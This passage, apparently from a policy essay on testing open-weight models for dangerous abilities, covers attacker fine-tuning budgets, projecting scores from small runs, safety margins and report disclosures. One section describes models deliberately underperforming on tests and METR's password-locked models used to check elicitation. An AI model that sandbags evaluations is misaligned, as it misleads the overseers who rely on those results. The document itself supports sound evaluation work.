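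For AI, the argument would be that governments know more about attackers than developers do and have other ways to stop the most capable ones. Governments should therefore set the largest attacker budget that developers have to test for, and take responsibility for attackers with larger budgets. This is only a comparison, since the nuclear rules don't cover AI. The EU's Code of Practice does something similar for the theft of model weights, but not for fine-tuning.

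A limit set by the government would apply to every developer, so none could choose a convenient attacker for itself. The government could also draw on intelligence that companies don't have. The American system for nuclear plants has existed since 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly reviews the assumed threat and revises it when necessary. The Commission publishes a general description of the attackers that plants must defend against but keeps details such as their specific weapons in restricted documents, which it can update without rewriting the rule. An AI regulator could similarly publish a range for the attacker's fine-tuning budget and give developers the exact figures in private.

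An official figure can still be wrong. Some commenters on the 2007 rule wanted operators to prepare for about 19 attackers, the number who took part in the September 11 attacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed, citing a government report that described the attacks as four separate hijackings, although the FBI had treated them as a single act by four coordinated teams. The commission says a statistical analysis helped it choose a number, but it keeps that number secret, so the public can't judge whether it is high enough. An AI regulator would face a problem similar to the one over the hijackings when deciding whether to count only one group's spending or also the published work that the group builds on.

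A power station's operator can also hire more guards when the threat grows, but the developer of an open-weight model can't add safeguards to files that people have already downloaded. The IAEA notes that governments may want to plan new facilities for stronger attackers than the current assessment indicates, because later upgrades are expensive. This reasoning is much stronger for open-weight models, so it supports assuming a large fine-tuning budget.

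The division of responsibility would also be harder to maintain. If attackers exceed what a power station's guards can handle, the police or the army can come to the site. A government can't defend a downloaded file that way, so it would have to catch the attackers, control dangerous materials or make computer systems harder to break into. If it did none of these, nobody would be protecting people from the richer attackers. The people at risk may live in other countries, whose governments had no say in setting the limit.

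### Combining the limits

| Limit | What testers need to know | Whom it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building a comparable model | The full cost, and who has the staff and data | Anyone who can't build their own | Very high for leading models; misses rich attackers without the skills |
| Share of the original training cost | The original training cost | No particular attacker | Depends on the developer's spending, not the attacker's |
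| Cheapest alternative route | The cost of making other models dangerous or hiring experts | Anyone for whom this model would be the cheapest option | Small savings add up; alternatives may be harder than they look |
| Most that similar attackers have spent | Past spending, and how much would go on AI | Attackers who resemble past ones | Few cases, and none of the totals is AI spending |
| Point where training stops helping | Scores at several budgets, with varied data and methods | Everyone | The plateau may come from the tester's data or method |
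| Decision by a public authority | Intelligence about attackers, and a policy decision | Attackers up to the official level | The figure may be wrong, and the government may not stop richer attackers |

Three of these limits work well together. A fine-tuning budget matters only if an attacker of concern could spend it, couldn't get the same result more cheaply another way, and couldn't build a comparable model. The test can stop when any of these conditions fails, so the upper limit is the lowest of the cost of building a comparable model, the cost of the cheapest alternative, and the most that such attackers are likely to spend. All three figures should be total costs, including labour, because comparing one attacker's computing bill with another's entire budget would be misleading.

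Taking the lowest of several uncertain figures has a drawback, because it tends to pick out whichever one the tester has underestimated most. Suppose a developer makes these estimates:

| Limit | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Building a comparable model | $6 million | $15 million |
| Cheapest alternative | $500,000 | $3 million |
| Most that such attackers are likely to spend | $1 million | $5 million |

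The lowest figure is $500,000 using the low estimates and $3 million using the high ones. If the weights will be public, the developer should use $3 million, because an underestimate could lead it to release a dangerous model that it couldn't take back. An overestimate would make the test more expensive than necessary and might lead the developer to withhold a safe model, but it could correct that later.

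A plateau in performance can justify stopping before the upper limit on fine-tuning if it persists when testers try new data and a second method. Developers could use a public authority's estimate of what attackers would spend instead of their own, since most companies have little information about that. The limit should not depend on what the model originally cost to train.

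## Testing below the assumed budget and projecting upwards

A developer that sets its upper limit at $3 million, as in the last example, may not have that much to spend on testing one model for one danger. It may also have less time than an attacker, who could take a year. METR's (2024) protocol for testing whether AI systems could do harm autonomously was meant for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

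Testers can instead fine-tune the model with several smaller budgets, measure how fast the score rises, and estimate the score at the full budget. Microsoft's framework seems to allow this, since it refers to extrapolating to attackers' resources. METR's protocol includes a similar step, in which evaluators adjust the measured score for later improvements before comparing it with the danger threshold. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the adjustment has to cover the fine-tuning others might do.

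### A worked projection

The figures in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes a model with three budgets, tests it for a dangerous skill, and treats a score of 53 percent as dangerous.

| Fine-tuning budget | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | Measured |
| $10,000 | 38% | Measured |
| $100,000 | 44% | Measured |
| $1 million | 50% (48–52%) | Projected |
| $10 million | 56% (52–60%) | Projected |

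Each tenfold increase in the budget adds 6 points, which gives a straight line if the budget is on a logarithmic scale:

projected score = 44 + 6 × log₁₀(budget ÷ $100,000)

The score has to rise another 9 points to reach 53, which takes 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 tenfold increases. The line therefore crosses the threshold at $100,000 × 10^1.5, or about $3.2 million.

The ranges in the table allow for uncertainty about the slope, which the developer thinks could be anywhere from 4 to 8 points per tenfold increase in budget. Projecting from the $100,000 result, the score at $1 million would be between 48 and 52 percent. Even the top of that range is below the threshold of 53, so the developer can narrowly clear the model for an attacker with up to $1 million. It can't clear the model for an attacker with $10 million, because most of the range at that budget is above the threshold. The budget at which the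 model becomes dangerous is much less certain than the score, and could be anywhere from $1.3 million to $18 million.

This calculation treats the 44 percent as exact. If the test had 200 questions, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 7 points, far more than the one point by which the model passed. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,500 independent questions, and OpenAI's hardest biology test for gpt-oss had 52. In its protocol, METR advises a developer whose result is this close to keep repeating the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or to treat the model as above the threshold. Repetition reduces the error from randomness between attempts, but it doesn't make up for having few distinct questions.

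The three runs cost $111,000 in total, about a ninth of the cost of one run at $1 million. But they can replace that run only if the larger budget would buy more of the same things. A line based mostly on spending on GPU hours is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by spending $1 million mostly on specialists.

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on how scores rise with fine-tuning comes from mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study this. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

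score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ computing)^B)

The midpoint is the amount of computing that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then trained it for another 50,000 hours. The scores closely followed the prediction.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared an S-shaped curve with a straight line like the one in the example. Both fitted the early scores of a 14-billion-parameter model almost perfectly, so the team continued training to nearly twice the original compute. A version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. Another version, trained on mathematics and code, levelled off, and the straight line predicted scores that were too high. Predictions were good for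 mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

The invented scores have the same ambiguity. An S-shaped curve with a start of 26, a ceiling of 50, a midpoint of $10,000 and a B of 0.48 also passes through 32, 38 and 44. It gives 47.6 percent at $1 million and 49.2 percent at $10 million, and never reaches 53. The straight line gives 56 percent at $10 million, yet both fit the three measured scores equally well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers can't reliably identify the ceiling without training long enough to approach it, so its main fits use the gain per tenfold increase in computing.

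Both experiments also projected much less far than the example, which projects by factors of 10 and 100. Cheng and colleagues projected to about twice the computing used for the fit, and the longest projection by Khatri and colleagues was from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU hours, a factor of 2.8. To stay within a factor of three of $1 million, the developer would need a run costing about $333,000. Without one, the projection to $1 million is doubtful, and the projection to $10 million is little more than a guess.

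These experiments also increased only the amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues trained their model on the same mathematics problems repeatedly, so their curve doesn't show how performance would change if someone bought ten times as many expert examples. A curve showing that would be more useful for domain training in biology, where specialists account for most of the cost.

### What breaks the straight line

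Scores can jump when a task has many steps and the model must get all of them right. Suppose an attack has 20 steps. If the model succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it completes 12 percent of attacks, and at 95 percent per step, it completes 36 percent. A steady improvement at each step looks like a sudden gain to a tester who records only complete attacks.

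AISI saw something similar when it varied how much compute models could use at run time. On its simulated company network, the number of steps models completed rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. But according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the entire attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens and counted only complete attacks would have recorded zero every time and projected zero for larger budgets too. Giving partial credit for each step makes the projection more reliable.

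A projection is also misleading when performance plateaus because the training data is poor. Testers who extended the plateau would conclude that the model is safe at any budget, even though an attacker could pay for better examples.

Someone may also find a better method after the test. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, calculating the model's final outputs with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. If the danger threshold were 53 percent, a tester using the old method would have concluded that no amount of computing would reach it. The change helped much less when combined with their other improvements, so testers can't just add 9 points to their estimates.

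The best method can also depend on the budget. Khatri and colleagues found that processing more problems at a time, or letting the model write longer answers, slowed progress at first but eventually led to higher scores. A tester who chose the method that worked best at $1,000 and used it for every run could underestimate what an attacker could achieve with $1 million.

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024) tries to predict improvements from new methods. It expresses each improvement as the multiple of training compute that would have had the same effect, and warns that the work involved a lot of guesswork. The same unit is useful for fine-tuning. If a new method made fine-tuning in the example five times as efficient, $1 million would have the effect of $5 million, and the projected score would be 54 percent instead of 50. If the true slope were 8 points, a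 method only a third more efficient would be enough to reach the threshold.

Finally, the model may underperform on purpose, or its developer may have trained it to fail a particular test. If the model never succeeds, reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to build on. Its scores would stay low until someone trained it on correct answers from another source, and might then jump. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) suggests trying the test procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure can't bring out the locked ability, testers shouldn't rely on it to find abilities they don't already know about.

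### Two cases about running the model

The following two cases are about the computing an attacker uses to run a finished model rather than to fine-tune it, but they still show what happens when testers project from a small amount of effort to a large one.

The first is OpenAI's estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of its professional hacking challenges. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the success rates they had measured:

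success within k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for similarity between attempts, which are independent if α is 1. With a lower α, a model that has failed is likely to fail again in the same way. The result is very sensitive to α. With a hypothetical p of 10 percent, reaching a 75 percent chance of at least one success takes 14 attempts if α is 1, about 173 if it is 0.5 and about 307 if it is 0.45.

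The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge. If more than a quarter were beyond it, no number of attempts would get it to 75 percent. Wallace and colleagues call their own estimate naive, and it is better to read it as "hundreds" than as 367.

An attacker could easily afford that many attempts. If each attempt uses 100,000 tokens at half a cent per thousand, as assumed earlier, 367 attempts at one challenge would cost about $184. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

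In the other case, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that larger token budgets raise success rates in hacking. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the slope for last year's model would have underestimated the gains for this year's.

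The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. AISI later found that on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. It suspects that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. AISI is still developing methods to forecast the results of large runs from small ones.

Testers can often avoid the problem for run-time computing by paying for the full budget. AISI's attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. That is much cheaper than a $1 million fine-tuning run, and testing at the full run-time budget removes one source of uncertainty from the projection.

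The limit on answer length can also change the apparent effect of fine-tuning. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. With a limit of 192 tokens per answer, fine-tuning seemed to raise the score from 1 to 14 percent. With 768 tokens, the original model had room to finish its reasoning and scored 24 percent, while the fine-tuned model scored 14.5 percent. A tester who projected from the shorter limit would have expected fine-tuning to raise the score at the longer limit, where it actually lowered it.

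The number of attempts matters for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues often found that reinforcement learning made a model more likely to succeed on one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. Testers should therefore draw the curve using the number of attempts the attacker could make.

### Safety margins and their reasons

A safety margin is an allowance for what the test may have missed. In the example, the central projection at $1 million is 50 percent. A developer can clear the model after adding a margin of 2 points, but a margin of 5 points brings the figure to 55 percent, which is too high. A developer who doesn't have to justify the margin could choose one that permits the release after seeing the result.

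The 2-point margin in the example comes from the range of slopes, so it should grow with the distance of the projection, to 4 points at $10 million. The margin doesn't cover better methods or deliberate underperformance, which need separate allowances.

Past improvements could justify a margin, but its size depends on which improvement is used. METR (2024) measured how much further work had improved GPT-4 on 195 tasks, mostly in computing and reasoning. OpenAI's further training of the raw model, before and after its first release, added 26 percentage points. METR then added another 8 points with better prompts, tools and extra computing, although that gain was within the margin of error. Adding 8 points to the 44 percent in the example gives 52, just below the threshold, and adding 26 gives 70. The smaller figure seems more relevant to a model that its developer has already trained well,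 but it came from one old model, and METR did not have access to the weights, which it says could probably produce significantly better results. METR also calls estimates based on this work very approximate.

METR's elicitation guidelines also suggest looking at why the model failed. If it refused, used the wrong format or stopped early, a little more training would probably fix the problem, so the guidelines advise testers to correct the failure and try again, or count it as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, still count as failures. Suppose 5 of the 56 points the model in the example lost were due to easily fixed errors. Its score at $100,000 would rise from 44 to 49 percent, and adding the usual 6 points would bring it to 55 percent at $1 million, above the threshold. This might count some improvements twice, because part of the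 6 points could come from fixing the same errors. METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

Developers can also build a margin into the threshold. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said in a comment on Anthropic's early safety policy that a model needed to succeed only 10 percent of the time to pass a task, with about $1,000 of run-time computing per task. A low threshold makes sense because an attacker could often turn occasional success into frequent success with more work. But a developer that combines a low threshold with a steep slope and an unusually rich attacker may withhold a safe model without noticing how cautious its assumptions are in total. Listing each allowance separately would make the combined margin easier to see.

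METR wants researchers to state that they believe their margin is sufficient, and recommends checking afterwards whether it was. Another team could try to improve on the result, or the developer could compare its projection with what people later achieve. If several projections turn out 5 points too low, the developer will have a much better basis for setting the next margin.

### What a report should disclose

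A reader who disagrees with an assumption should be able to change it and work out what difference it makes. The table shows what a report on the invented model might contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Organised group that can recruit ten specialists but can't build a comparable model |
| Data | 6,000 new expert examples, plus public datasets |
| Expert labour | 6,000 specialist hours ($600,000) and one engineer for six months ($100,000) |
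| Computing | 100,000 GPU hours ($295,000) |
| Total money and time | About $1 million over six months |
| Actual spending | $111,000 on three runs, the largest with a tenth of the data, labour and computing above |
| Curve | 32%, 38% and 44%, with 48–52% projected at $1 million and a threshold of 53% |
| Run-time limits | One attempt per question, up to 1 million tokens |
| Margin | Slopes of 4 to 8 points per tenfold increase; no allowance for error in the 44% or for later methods |
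| Date | Tested in December 2026; repeat by June 2027 |

The developer should write down the actor, the threshold and the rule for choosing the margin before it sees any scores, in line with Zhang's proposal to fix the attacker's profile in advance. The row for actual spending keeps readers from mistaking a $111,000 test for a $1 million one, an easy mistake to make when reading OpenAI's report on gpt-oss. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the effort until scores stop improving and showing that they have stopped. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, as it is here, the developer should report that and call the last score a lower bound.

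The date matters because even the trends behind a projection can change within months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, about half its estimate from the previous November. It later found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60 percent steeper when each model could use 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.
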